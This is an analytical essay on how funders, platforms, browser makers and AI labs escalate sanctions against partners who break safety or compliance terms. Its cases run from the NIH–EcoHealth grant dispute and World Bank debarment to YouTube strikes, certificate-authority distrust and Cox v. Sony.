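Three days after EcoHealth agreed to the narrower measure, NIH terminated the whole grant "for convenience". The HHS Office of Inspector General found that convenience was not a valid ground. NIH also failed in its notice to explain EcoHealth's right to appeal, name an official to receive an appeal, or give EcoHealth a chance to submit evidence. The termination was too harsh, given that EcoHealth had just accepted a lesser restriction. It was also poorly founded because NIH had not established any violation.

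EcoHealth appealed in May. On 8 July, 75 days after terminating the grant, NIH reversed the termination but suspended all work in the same letter, citing reports of serious biosafety problems at the Wuhan institute. The suspension had a better legal basis than the termination, because the rules let NIH act at once to protect public health. But some of NIH's demands were unrealistic. EcoHealth had to arrange for outside inspectors to examine the Wuhan laboratory and find out whether its staff had held the Covid virus before December 2019. An American non-profit had little chance of persuading a Chinese state institute to accept that in the middle of the pandemic. A suspension works like a termination without the formal decision when the partner can't meet the conditions for lifting it, and this one lasted more than two years.

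### The missing notebooks

NIH asked for the overdue report in July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August. NIH concluded that one of the experiments had probably crossed the tenfold threshold. EcoHealth answered that it had already reported the same experiment in April 2018. NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that the two reports described different experiments, and in November they asked for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks to check.

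The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked its grantee EcoHealth Alliance for records held by the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but EcoHealth didn't have them. Its staff had met the institute's staff in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, but its contract with the institute did not include the required right to see records, and the institute stopped cooperating after the Covid outbreak. EcoHealth forwarded NIH's letter to the institute and received nothing. On 19 August 2022, NIH terminated the part of the grant that paid for work in Wuhan and offered to renegotiate the rest.

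This was probably NIH's soundest measure. NIH gave a reason that anyone could check, the missing notebooks, and allowed an appeal. It removed the one organisation it couldn't inspect. The delay did little damage because Wuhan had received no money from the grant since April 2020.

Nobody has settled whether EcoHealth broke the safety term. If the experiment took place the year before, as EcoHealth claimed, it was done under the award that lacked the term, but HHS maintains that the term applied throughout. The inspector general did not assess the science but agreed with NIH that describing an experiment in an annual report is not immediate notification. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either experiment was connected to the Covid virus.

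### The audit and the renewed grant

The inspector general published its findings in January 2023 and criticised both NIH and EcoHealth. It had checked 150 of EcoHealth's transactions, worth about $2.6 million, and found $89,171 in unallowable costs, mostly from breaches of the rules on salaries, bonuses, tuition and travel. According to The Intercept (2023), EcoHealth said it had repaid the money and that the sum was 1 per cent of its NIH awards. Repayment was a sufficient response to mistakes of this size.

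The auditors also recommended that NIH consider referring the Wuhan institute for debarment. HHS suspended the institute from federal funding in July 2023. The institute did not reply within 30 days, and in September HHS debarred it for ten years. The debarment may have had little practical effect, since the institute was already getting no money from the grant, but it prevented other federal grantees from bringing the institute back into federally funded work.

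In 2023 NIH restarted EcoHealth's grant without the Wuhan institute and with additional conditions. This would have been a reasonable solution if the only problem had been a foreign laboratory that nobody could inspect, but NIH had not yet established whether EcoHealth itself was telling the truth.

### Debarment

EcoHealth had blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's computer system, but NIH examined the system's records and found no lockout. EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021, and could have submitted the report on any of them. Its president, Peter Daszak, had also written in an October 2021 email that EcoHealth had assumed it no longer needed to file the report once NIH renewed the grant. Republican and Democratic staff on a congressional committee separately questioned EcoHealth's truthfulness.

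On 15 May 2024, HHS suspended EcoHealth from all federal awards and proposed to debar it. Under federal rules, this kind of suspension excludes an organisation while an official decides on debarment. Although temporary, it is severe because it takes effect before the organisation can reply.

Whether HHS acted too late depends on what it was responding to. If it thought EcoHealth's oversight of dangerous viruses was a threat to the public, HHS was far too lenient. It had known about the suspicious experiment for 33 months, and EcoHealth still had three active NIH grants for research on emerging viruses. If the main problem was dishonesty, the timing makes more sense, because NIH gave the debarring official its analysis of the computer records only that month.

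In September 2024, EcoHealth proposed a settlement that HHS found inaccurate and too vague about internal controls. HHS renewed its case in December. EcoHealth then dismissed Daszak, effective 6 January 2025, offered to accept an independent monitor, and promised not to carry out or fund research on recombinant viruses, which are made by combining genetic material from different sources. On 17 January, HHS debarred EcoHealth for five years from the start of its suspension, until 14 May 2029.

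Federal rules say that a debarment should not normally exceed three years. To justify debarring EcoHealth for five, HHS considered 20 factors. It treated ten as aggravating and one, Daszak's dismissal, as mitigating but of limited weight. It found one inapplicable and said it had too little information to judge the other eight. The ten aggravating factors overlap, since HHS supported five of them with almost the same passage about EcoHealth's late reforms. One of the eight factors it couldn't judge was repayment, although its own inspector general had recorded EcoHealth's statement that it had repaid the disputed money.

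HHS had good grounds for excluding EcoHealth, mainly the group's false account of the lockout and its weak efforts to get the notebooks. Extending the exclusion from three years to five is harder to defend. HHS reasoned that EcoHealth's reforms had come too late to be sincere. A partner that can always save itself by reforming at the last moment has no reason to reform earlier, but if it expects the enforcer to reject late reforms, it has no reason to make them at all. HHS could have kept both incentives by imposing three years if the reforms were real and five if they were not.

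### The World Bank's conditional release

The World Bank builds this kind of incentive into most of its debarments. The Bank lends to governments, which hire firms to build roads or supply hospitals. If a firm commits fraud, corruption, collusion or coercion on such a project, or obstructs an investigation, the Bank can bar it from future projects. It can also reprimand the firm, require it to pay back money, or impose *conditional non-debarment*, which lets the firm keep working on Bank projects as long as it carries out agreed reforms. The system does not cover breaches of safety rules as such.

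Under guidelines that the World Bank issued in 2011, the usual starting point is a three-year debarment with *conditional release*. The debarment ends after three years only if the firm has satisfied the Bank's integrity compliance officer that it has a working programme to prevent further misconduct. The Bank adds one to five years if the misconduct was especially severe, for instance because senior managers took part, and ten years if it has sanctioned the firm before. It can shorten the debarment by up to a third for cooperation with investigators and by up to half for voluntary reforms.

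Suppose a firm's managers helped to falsify a bid. The Bank might raise the minimum from three years to four, then reduce it by a quarter, back to three, because the firm handed over its records. The firm can estimate much of this in advance, so it knows how much cooperation would help before deciding whether to cooperate.

Under conditional release, EcoHealth's new leadership and independent monitor could have served as conditions for ending its debarment. Federal rules do allow a debarred organisation to ask for a shorter period, for example after a genuine change of management, but the debarring official can refuse. But conditional release has no end date for a firm that never reforms. A small contractor may stay debarred because a compliance programme would cost more than it could ever earn from the Bank's projects.

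Since 2010, the Bank and four regional development banks have generally recognised one another's debarments if they last more than a year, so a firm that the Bank debars can't simply move to the Asian Development Bank. Tarnbrook, by contrast, could probably sign up with a rival lab the same week.

### Is a funding cutoff too severe to use?

The oldest objection to cutting off public funds is that the threat is not credible, because a cutoff would harm the people the money was meant to help and annoy their representatives in Congress. In 1965, federal officials held back about $30 million from Chicago's public schools over suspected racial segregation. The mayor, Richard Daley, complained to President Johnson, and the government released the money within days.

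In *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes* (Yale Law Journal, 2014), Eloise Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that federal agencies should more often threaten to cut off funds to states and local governments that break the terms of their grants. She thinks four common objections don't justify the agencies' reluctance: that a cutoff hurts the programme's beneficiaries, that the federal government should not push states around, that agencies are badly suited to the task, and that politics will stop them.

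The history of school desegregation gives her some support. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed agencies to withhold money from segregated schools, but only after seeking voluntary compliance and holding a hearing, and only from the programme where they had found discrimination. In the eleven states of the old Confederacy, the share of black children who attended school with white children rose from about 1 per cent in 1964 to about 32 per cent in 1968. Court orders and a large increase in federal school funding also contributed, so the threat of a cutoff doesn't explain the whole rise. The cutoff was also the last step of a graduated response, and the law limited its scope enough that agencies could use it.

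Her opponents can still point out that the threat worked badly against Chicago, which resembles a partner the enforcer can't do without. Research funders face a further difficulty because a small research group that loses its only grant may close, and its staff will take their knowledge elsewhere, whereas a state that loses education money can apply again the following year.

Since 2025, American agencies have been quite willing to cut off funds, mostly for reasons other than violations. *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Education Department ended more than $2 billion in unfinished grants in 2025, often over the objections of courts. Agencies relied on a clause that lets them end a grant that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". The National Law Review reports that on 17 July 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled for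 a group of states that had challenged this use of the clause.

Terminations of this kind weaken the deterrent against safety violations. In the earlier worked example, the partner faced a binding threat of termination, which would lose it 20 units. With a 15 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss was 3, enough to deter a violation worth 2. Suppose the grantee now believes it has a 40 per cent chance of losing the grant anyway, for political reasons. The grant is then worth only 12 units to it on average, and the expected loss from a violation falls to 1.8, which is too little to deter a violation worth 2.

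The White House budget office, OMB, has proposed making such terminations easier. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that an agency could end a grant whenever it determined that doing so was in the agency's interest. It could also suspend a grant on the same ground, for up to 90 days according to Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026). A 90-day limit would be an improvement on EcoHealth's suspension of more than two years. But the agency would not have to suspect the grantee of wrongdoing, so other funders couldn't infer wrongdoing from a suspension.

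One can reasonably argue that an elected government should be free to stop paying for work it no longer wants. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that OMB's proposed grants rule would politicise both the choice of grantees and the cancellation of their grants. In September, Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule until 11 December 2026. AIBS, an association of biologists, opposes the rule. Its appeal, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), says the National Science Foundation has removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal, while other agencies are still adopting parts of the proposal.

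A funder that wants its safety terms to deter violations should therefore distinguish terminations for violations from terminations for other reasons. It can state in each notice whether it found a violation, and let grantees that lose funding for other reasons finish the current year.

### The order on dangerous biological research

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that directs agencies to include new enforcement terms in every federal life-science grant. A grantee that violates these terms may lose its current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. An agency may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the institution that employs them.

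Under the last provision, if one of a university's 200 life-science laboratories breaks the rule, all 200 could lose their funding. This gives the university a strong incentive to supervise its laboratories, which it can do much better than a distant agency. It also gives a junior researcher who notices a violation a good reason to keep quiet, since hundreds of colleagues could lose their jobs if the violation is reported. Because five years is the maximum exclusion under the order, agencies could reduce this danger by promising a much shorter exclusion, or none, to institutions that report themselves.

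A severe penalty also requires a clear rule. In June 2025, NIH told grantees to search their projects for dangerous gain-of-function research and report it by the end of the month. The order had given the White House science office 120 days to revise its policy on such research, but the deadline passed that September without a new policy. Researchers who can't tell what the rule covers may abandon safe and useful work, such as studies of how a disease becomes resistant to drugs. EcoHealth and NIH argued for years even over a term that specified a number.

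### Grants for AI research

A US agency that funds AI research can use the same graded measures as NIH. But the federal rules on noncompliance, termination and objections don't mention AI or safety; they let an agency enforce the law and the terms of the award. If the award doesn't say how the grantee must store a dangerous model and the model leaks, the agency has no violation to respond to unless a law applies.

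US tax rules for private foundations have a similar gap. When a foundation gives money to a company or another organisation that isn't a public charity, the rules generally require a written agreement that the grantee will report on its spending and repay any money it uses for other purposes. If the grantee diverts money, the foundation must try to recover it and withhold further payments until the grantee gives assurances. But if a grantee spent every dollar on the approved project and then published instructions for making a pathogen, these rules would not require the foundation to respond, because no money was diverted. The foundation has to cover such cases in its own safety terms.

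Paying in stages helps a funder enforce a grant's terms. Suppose a foundation grants $1.2 million to a group that tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, and pays $300,000 up front and every six months after that. If the group breaks a storage rule in the second month, the foundation can still withhold $900,000. By the thirteenth month it can withhold only $300,000, and after the last payment it can withhold nothing. The foundation could instead pay $250,000 each time and keep the remaining $200,000 until the group shows that it has deleted or secured its most dangerous results.

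Demanding the return of money already spent is a weaker threat. A non-profit with $100,000 in the bank can't repay $900,000, and a foundation that sued for it would probably force the group to close. A demand for unspent money is easier to enforce. The foundation can also stop paying for the computing that the risky tests need but keep paying salaries. This protects junior staff who had no part in the violation and retains people who can explain what happened.

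Foundations that fund the same group can multiply the effect of a sanction by telling one another about it. In a small field, a false accusation shared this way would be almost as damaging as a debarment. Foundations could follow the federal rule and share a finding only after the grantee has had its appeal, except to warn urgently of a hazard that is still present.

### Why an investor has different tools

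An investor who buys new shares in an AI company pays at the start, and the company normally doesn't have to return the money. If the company later violates its safety commitments, the investor has no instalments to withhold. Selling the shares to someone else doesn't take money out of the company, and the investor loses its vote. A sale by a famous investor may embarrass the company or make fundraising harder, but it can also leave the shares with someone who cares less about safety.

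Shareholders have more influence than grant-makers while they hold shares. They can question the managers, vote against directors, and refuse to invest in the next funding round. With enough votes, they can replace the people who run the company, which a grant-maker usually can't do. A large early investor may also have negotiated a board seat, a right to inspect records, or a veto over certain decisions.

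An investor loses money when it punishes a company it partly owns. If a fund holds shares worth $50 million and a public dispute over safety lowers their price by a fifth, the fund loses $10 million, whereas a foundation that withholds a $300,000 grant instalment keeps the money. An investor can reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing on safety terms before it pays, for example by investing in two stages and making the second stage conditional on an outside safety audit. Until it pays the second part, it has much the same leverage as a grant-maker.

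## How online platforms and browser makers penalise repeat violators

YouTube and Facebook have too many users to discuss each violation individually, as a foundation's board can with its grantees, so they count violations and attach a set penalty to each count. Browser makers supervise only a few dozen companies, but millions of websites depend on them, and a badly planned cutoff would lock visitors out of those sites.

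### How strikes add up

A *strike* is a recorded violation that counts towards a harsher penalty until it expires. YouTube says a channel can receive a strike for any content on it, including comments and links, but the first violation typically brings only a warning.

| Stage | What the channel loses | When the record expires |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The offending content | 90 days after the creator completes an optional training course |
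| First strike | The right to post for one week | After 90 days |
| Second strike within 90 days | The right to post for two weeks | 90 days after YouTube issued it |
| Third strike within 90 days | Possibly the whole channel, permanently | 90 days after YouTube issued it, if the channel survives |

If the creator breaks the same policy again during the 90 days after the course, the warning may stay and the channel may get a strike. YouTube used to give each channel one warning in its lifetime. According to YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, it now gives a separate warning for each policy, so a creator who breaks several policies can get several warnings before the first strike.

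YouTube may skip all these steps and close a channel over a single case of severe abuse. Creators can't clear a strike by deleting the video or avoid a penalty by opening another channel.

Expiry gives creators a reason to behave after a strike, but it also lets repeat violators avoid termination if they space out their violations. A channel that earns a strike every 46 days never has three live strikes at once. It could break the rules about eight times a year and lose two weeks of posting almost every time, unless YouTube decided to close it anyway.

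Facebook's system is more lenient on minor violations. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) announced that Meta, Facebook's owner, would normally start restricting accounts only at the seventh violation, after warnings and explanations. Some serious violations, including terrorism, child exploitation and drug sales, would still have immediate consequences. Facebook had previously moved quickly to long penalties, such as a 30-day block on posting. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's content decisions, had long raised concerns that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque.

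The long blocks also made persistent violators harder to identify, because somebody who can't post for 30 days can't add to their record. Bickert acknowledges that the blocks sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. However, Facebook counts only the violations it detects towards the new threshold of seven. If it detects one in five, a user reaches the seventh strike after 35 violations on average.

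Meta defended the reform by citing its own analysis, which found that nearly 80 per cent of users with few strikes don't violate the rules again in the next 60 days. That figure has no control group. If 75 per cent of similar users would have stayed out of trouble for 60 days without any warning, the warnings would explain only 5 of the 80 percentage points. Meta could have measured the effect by randomly giving some users a warning and others a short block. The figure also can't show that seven is a better threshold than four, because it covers only users with few strikes.

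In 2019, YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* gave a similar figure: 94 per cent of people who receive a first strike never get a second. This presumably includes people who stopped posting. Both figures fit the idea that most violators make an honest mistake and need only an explanation, but they are also consistent with the explanation making no difference.

### What European law adds to the count

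A simple count of violations is harsh on people who post a lot. Suppose a broadcaster uploads 3,000 clips in three months and three are illegal, while another user uploads four clips and three are illegal. A simple count treats them the same, although only the second user seems to be using the platform mainly for illegal content.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms to consider this difference. The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* obliges them to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case individually and consider at least four factors:

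- the number of illegal items in a given period
- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

Platforms must also publish their policy on such misuse, with examples of what they take into account and how long a suspension lasts. They must follow the same procedure to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send baseless complaints. An AI lab could use a similar rule against a company that keeps making baseless reports about a competitor.

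Article 23 sets a minimum response to illegal content. Platforms can still enforce their own terms in other ways, and most strikes are for content that breaks a platform's rules but isn't manifestly illegal.

### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's mild response to one business user did far more damage than its leniency towards ordinary users. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let the quiz collect data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that it had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's terms by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

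Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, when the Guardian reported it. Facebook then removed the quiz and demanded that everyone who had received the data delete it and certify the deletion. Cambridge Analytica didn't sign a formal certificate until April 2017. In the meantime, Facebook didn't inspect the firm's computers or tell the affected users, and it let the firm keep buying advertisements.

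In March 2018, journalists told Facebook they had evidence that some of the data still existed. Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica on 16 March, the day before the story appeared, and hired forensic auditors the following week. In April, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that not banning Cambridge Analytica in 2015 had been a mistake.

Facebook's demand for deletion was a reasonable first step, but it accepted the firm's promise without checking that the firm had deleted the data. Facebook could have set a two-week deadline, sent the auditors in 2016, and suspended the firm's advertising account until they had finished. If the firm had refused to let them in, Facebook would have had good reason to doubt the promise.

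An audit might still have failed, because a single employee could have kept a copy on a portable drive. A lab can check from outside whether Tarnbrook's filter is running by sending test questions, but it has no similar test for whether a partner has deleted a dataset. When the violation consists of taking information, a lab has to rely more on controlling access beforehand.

### Certificate authorities

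When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It relies on a *certificate authority*, a company that checks who controls a web address and issues a digital certificate confirming it. Each browser uses a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* points out that any authority on the list can issue a certificate for almost any address, unless technical restrictions prevent it. One careless authority can therefore endanger visitors to websites that never did business with it.

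Browser makers, mainly Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, enforce the rules for certificate authorities. Their harshest penalty is to remove an authority from the list of those their browsers trust, after which visitors to its customers' websites see a full-page warning. In the first big case, removal was close to an all-or-nothing response. Browser makers have since learned to treat an authority's certificates differently depending on their date, which has made removal much easier to use.

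In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates for Google, Microsoft, Skype and others. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that July and revoked the false certificates it found, but didn't warn the browser makers. It missed one for Google, which somebody used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. One of those users reported a strange warning at the end of August, and within a day or two the main browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities.

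Browser makers could not block only the false certificates, because nobody knew how many there were. According to ITLDC, Mozilla first reported more than 200, and investigators later identified 531 but couldn't establish the exact total because DigiNotar's logs were poor. Any certificate from the company might have been issued by an attacker, even one that appeared to be years old.

The removal hurt the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for many of its own websites. Browser makers initially exempted the government's certificates at its request, but dropped the exemption within days, when investigators could no longer rule out that the attackers had also reached the systems that issued them. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week so that the government could replace its certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. Browser makers risked little by acting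 fast, because few websites outside the Netherlands depended on DigiNotar.

**Symantec, 2017 to 2018.** In 2015, Google discovered that staff at Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities in the world, had issued test certificates for Google's addresses without permission. In response, Google required Symantec to enter every new certificate from June 2016 in public logs that anyone could inspect. In early 2017, an outside researcher found more improper certificates. Google said its investigation had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127.

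By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates at the start of 2015. If Chrome had rejected them overnight, its users would have seen warnings on many websites, and many would have switched to a browser that still opened the pages. Website owners would all have needed replacements at once, from competitors that had never handled so many orders. Google therefore phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates over more than a year.

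| Date | What changed in Chrome |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | New Symantec certificates had to come from systems run by another authority |
| April 2018 | Certificates from before June 2016 stopped working |
| October 2018 | All remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems stopped working |

Browser makers rejected the oldest certificates first because Symantec had not been required to log all of them, which made them the hardest to check. A competitor, DigiCert, bought Symantec's certificate business in October 2017 and took over its customers, which solved much of the problem of finding replacements. Even so, Mozilla postponed its final step in October 2018 because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still used certificates it was about to reject.

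Google's delay in dropping Symantec left the public relying on a certificate authority that Google no longer trusted. The delay was defensible because nobody had shown that attackers were using Symantec's improper certificates, whereas in the DigiNotar case people in Iran were already losing their privacy.

**Entrust, 2024.** Google next removed Entrust, a sizeable authority whose customers included MoneyGram and the accounting firm EY. 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year* (2024) reports that Google cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Google announced in June that Chrome would reject any Entrust certificate issued after the end of October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Certificates issued before then would keep working until they expired.

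Google stopped trusting Entrust because of its record of promising repairs and not delivering them, and cited no single grave offence. According to SoylentNews' *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*, Mozilla had published a long list of problems with Entrust's certificates from March to May 2024. Entrust acknowledged its procedural failures only after its first reply drew harsh criticism. It might well have survived any one of these incidents. In early 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another certificate authority.

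### Why a cut-off date protects existing users

The method works only if the enforcer can tell when an authority issued a certificate. The authority writes the date in the certificate, so it can falsify it. In 2016, Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated security method. Chrome now uses the time at which a public log first recorded the certificate, which neither the authority nor someone who breaks into it can backdate alone.

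Suppose 120,000 websites use one-year certificates from the same authority, with renewals spread evenly over the year. If a browser removes the authority immediately, all 120,000 stop working properly on the same day. If it rejects only new certificates, about 10,000 owners a month have to buy from another authority when they renew. A website breaks only if its owner overlooks the change and renews with the old authority.

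A dated removal is therefore a far more credible threat than an immediate one. In the earlier worked example, the partner ignored the threat of termination because the enforcer would have lost 8 units to prevent a harm of 3. If most of those 8 units come from disruption to existing users, a cut-off date avoids most of the loss, while the partner still loses its future business.

Google has since used the method on smaller authorities. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would reject certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock if a log first recorded them after 31 July 2025, again citing compliance failures and unmet promises. Chunghwa replied that the decision had nothing to do with any cybersecurity problem, according to Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025). Both statements can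 be true, since an authority can break rules repeatedly without an attacker exploiting it. Chrome accounts for about 65 per cent of browser use, so ordinary websites have little reason to buy certificates that it rejects.

In 2026, the Spanish certificate authority Firmaprofesional accepted removal without contesting it. A new Chrome rule required each trusted hierarchy of certificates to serve websites only, but Firmaprofesional's also served purposes such as electronic signatures. In *Firmaprofesional*, posted on Mozilla's public incident tracker, clopez (2026) admitted on the company's behalf that it had twice confirmed to Google that it intended to comply and had left three other messages unanswered. The rule took effect on 15 June. On 10 July, Google notified the company of six certificates that broke the rule and set 30 September as the cut-off date. The company's own review found a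 seventh. Firmaprofesional moved its website business to DigiCert during August, leaving 948 older certificates in use.

None of the seven had ever issued a certificate to a website, so the direct danger was probably small. But Google went further than Facebook, which had settled for a signed assurance from Cambridge Analytica. Google could compare Firmaprofesional's promises with the certificates, which anyone can examine.

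A cut-off date doesn't help when the existing certificates are the danger, as DigiNotar's were. Google is preparing for a similar case that involves no misconduct. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Chrome will stop trusting one common type of key used by certificate authorities from 15 March 2027, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Websites that depend on those keys will need new certificates by then, however recently they bought their current ones.

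Authorities also face a smaller measure that is hard on their customers. When an authority issues certificates that break its own policy, industry rules require it to cancel them within five days. This happened twice in July 2026 at HARICA, which supplies universities and research networks. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) warned administrators that they had to renew their certificates again even if they had done so after the first mistake. HARICA's customers therefore did much of the work of correcting its errors. An authority that wants to keep its customers has a strong incentive to delay cancellation, so a short deadline works only if someone checks that the authority meets it.

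### Cox v. Sony and the fear of liability

A browser maker usually decides for itself whether to keep trusting a certificate authority, but American internet providers long risked being punished in court for keeping a customer. In about two years, record companies including Sony sent Cox Communications 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had apparently used to share music illegally. Cox, which had around six million subscribers, used a graduated response. National Law Review's *Knowledge Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a warning after the second notice, then suspensions until the subscriber acknowledged the warning, and termination after the thirteenth notice.

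*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. According to Mondaq, Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement identified. Like Meta's figure, this came from the company whose system was in question.

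A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because Cox had kept serving people it knew were infringing. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Writing for seven justices, Clarence Thomas held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way, and that knowing about repeat infringers and failing to disconnect them is not enough to prove intent. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

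Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability too much. Sotomayor thought Cox didn't know who was infringing. A notice identifies a connection, which may belong to a family, a hospital, a university residence or a smaller provider with thousands of customers. An AI lab has the same problem with a reseller that sends all its customers' questions through one API key.

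The size of the liability can push an enforcer towards either extreme. Suppose a subscriber pays $960 a year, and keeping the account after one notice carries a 2 per cent chance of a $100,000 award (the subscription price and the chance are invented). The provider's expected loss from keeping the account is $2,000, which is more than the subscription brings in, so it does better to disconnect the whole household over one unverified notice. If the provider faces no liability, disconnecting a subscriber loses it $960 and saves it nothing, so it may never go beyond warnings.

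Congress had tried to encourage something between these extremes. A 1998 law protects providers from damages if they adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". They can therefore start with warnings, as long as termination is a real possibility. In an earlier case, an appeals court ruled that Cox didn't qualify because it hadn't reasonably implemented its policy. The Supreme Court's ruling leaves internet providers with much less need for this protection. Sotomayor wrote that the ruling makes it obsolete, and National Law Review predicts that some providers will reconsider what they spend on enforcement.

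The ruling may also help by making providers more willing to read their notices and investigate, since a company that becomes liable for what it knows has a reason not to look. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, which he thinks could have preserved the older case law while still treating loss of internet access as a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to an AI lab. According to National Law Review, the same reasoning could protect cloud providers, and Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, suggests lawyers might cite the case in disputes over AI systems that go wrong. But the ruling concerns copyright, and if someone used Tarnbrook's assistant to poison people, the victims would sue under other laws. The Court also left open a separate kind of copyright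 liability, for companies that can supervise an infringer and profit directly from the infringement. Cox avoided this liability in the appeals court partly because subscribers paid the same fee whatever they did online. Tarnbrook pays its lab for every question, so the lab would find that defence harder to use.

### What a lab can borrow

Strike systems suit a lab's thousands of small customers better than its few large partners. A platform can tolerate six offensive posts from one person because each usually does limited harm and investigating every case would take too many reviewers. A lab with 30 large partners can investigate every violation, so it has no reason to wait for several violations as serious as a poison recipe before it acts. A partner's total number of violations may also mostly reflect how many questions its customers ask. Better guides are the factors European platforms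 must consider, which include the proportion of activity that breaks the rules, the gravity of the violations and the violator's intention.

The cut-off date is more promising. A lab could stop Tarnbrook from signing up new customers after 1 March but let existing ones keep the assistant until their contracts end. That would suit a partner with a long record of late reports and half-finished repairs, like Entrust's. It would suit the missing filter less well, because Tarnbrook's existing customers ask new questions every day and any of the answers could be dangerous. The lab would have to screen their traffic until they left.

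Short contracts make this kind of exit faster. Since March 2026, a website certificate has lasted at most 200 days, so an authority that loses a browser's trust has almost no working certificates left seven months later. If Tarnbrook sold its assistant on five-year contracts, its exit could take five years. The lab could limit those contracts to a year, though hospitals may reasonably want a longer guarantee of supply.

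Replacing a supplier is also harder in AI. A website owner can get an equivalent certificate from another authority within a day, sometimes for free, whereas a hospital has to test a new assistant before its pharmacists rely on it. The lab could prepare by finding another deployer to take over the hospitals, as DigiCert took over Symantec's customers. The lab would be wise to do this before sending the first warning to a partner of Symantec's size, because the partner knows the lab can't easily remove it until a replacement exists.

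## When immediate cutoff is justified and what it costs

Supporters of graduated and all-or-nothing responses agree that an enforcer should sometimes skip the lower steps. Even a firm supporter of graduated responses probably wouldn't have sent DigiNotar a warning letter while somebody was using its certificates to spy on people in Iran. The two sides disagree about how often to skip those steps, and their reasons don't all support the same kind of cutoff.

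### Grounds for skipping the lower steps

The most obvious reason to cut off a partner immediately is the risk of grave or irreversible harm. A system of warnings makes sense only if the first few violations are tolerable. If Tarnbrook's assistant gives somebody a recipe for a poison, the lab can't take the recipe back, but it can restore Tarnbrook's access the next morning if the suspension was a mistake. That difference is a good reason to act on weak evidence, but not necessarily to choose suspension, because the lab might stop the recipes just as well by screening Tarnbrook's traffic.

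A cutoff also prevents only future harm. Suppose Tarnbrook had restored its filter before the customer's screenshot arrived, and the lab confirmed the repair with its test questions. Suspending Tarnbrook that day would not undo any harm from the previous eleven weeks. The lab might still want to punish the company, but it could finish its inquiry first. Acting immediately is justified only if the harm is still happening or could start again before anybody noticed.

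If a partner lies in one report, its other reports become doubtful too. Tarnbrook's false monthly statements are therefore a strong reason for termination, but they are a reason for immediate suspension only if the lab has no other way to find out whether the hazard continues. The lab can test the filter with its own questions, whereas it would have no way to test a claim that Tarnbrook had deleted a stolen dataset. False statements are also a worse sign if a director ordered them than if a clerk signed them without checking.

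Immediate cutoff is also justified when an enforcer has no partial measure that works, but an enforcer can create this situation by neglect. A lab that has never built a way to screen one customer's traffic will have to suspend the whole account in every emergency. That may be the right decision at the time, but the lab should build the missing tool afterwards. Microsoft was able to disable some of the Israeli defence ministry's services and leave the rest running only because it could tell them apart.

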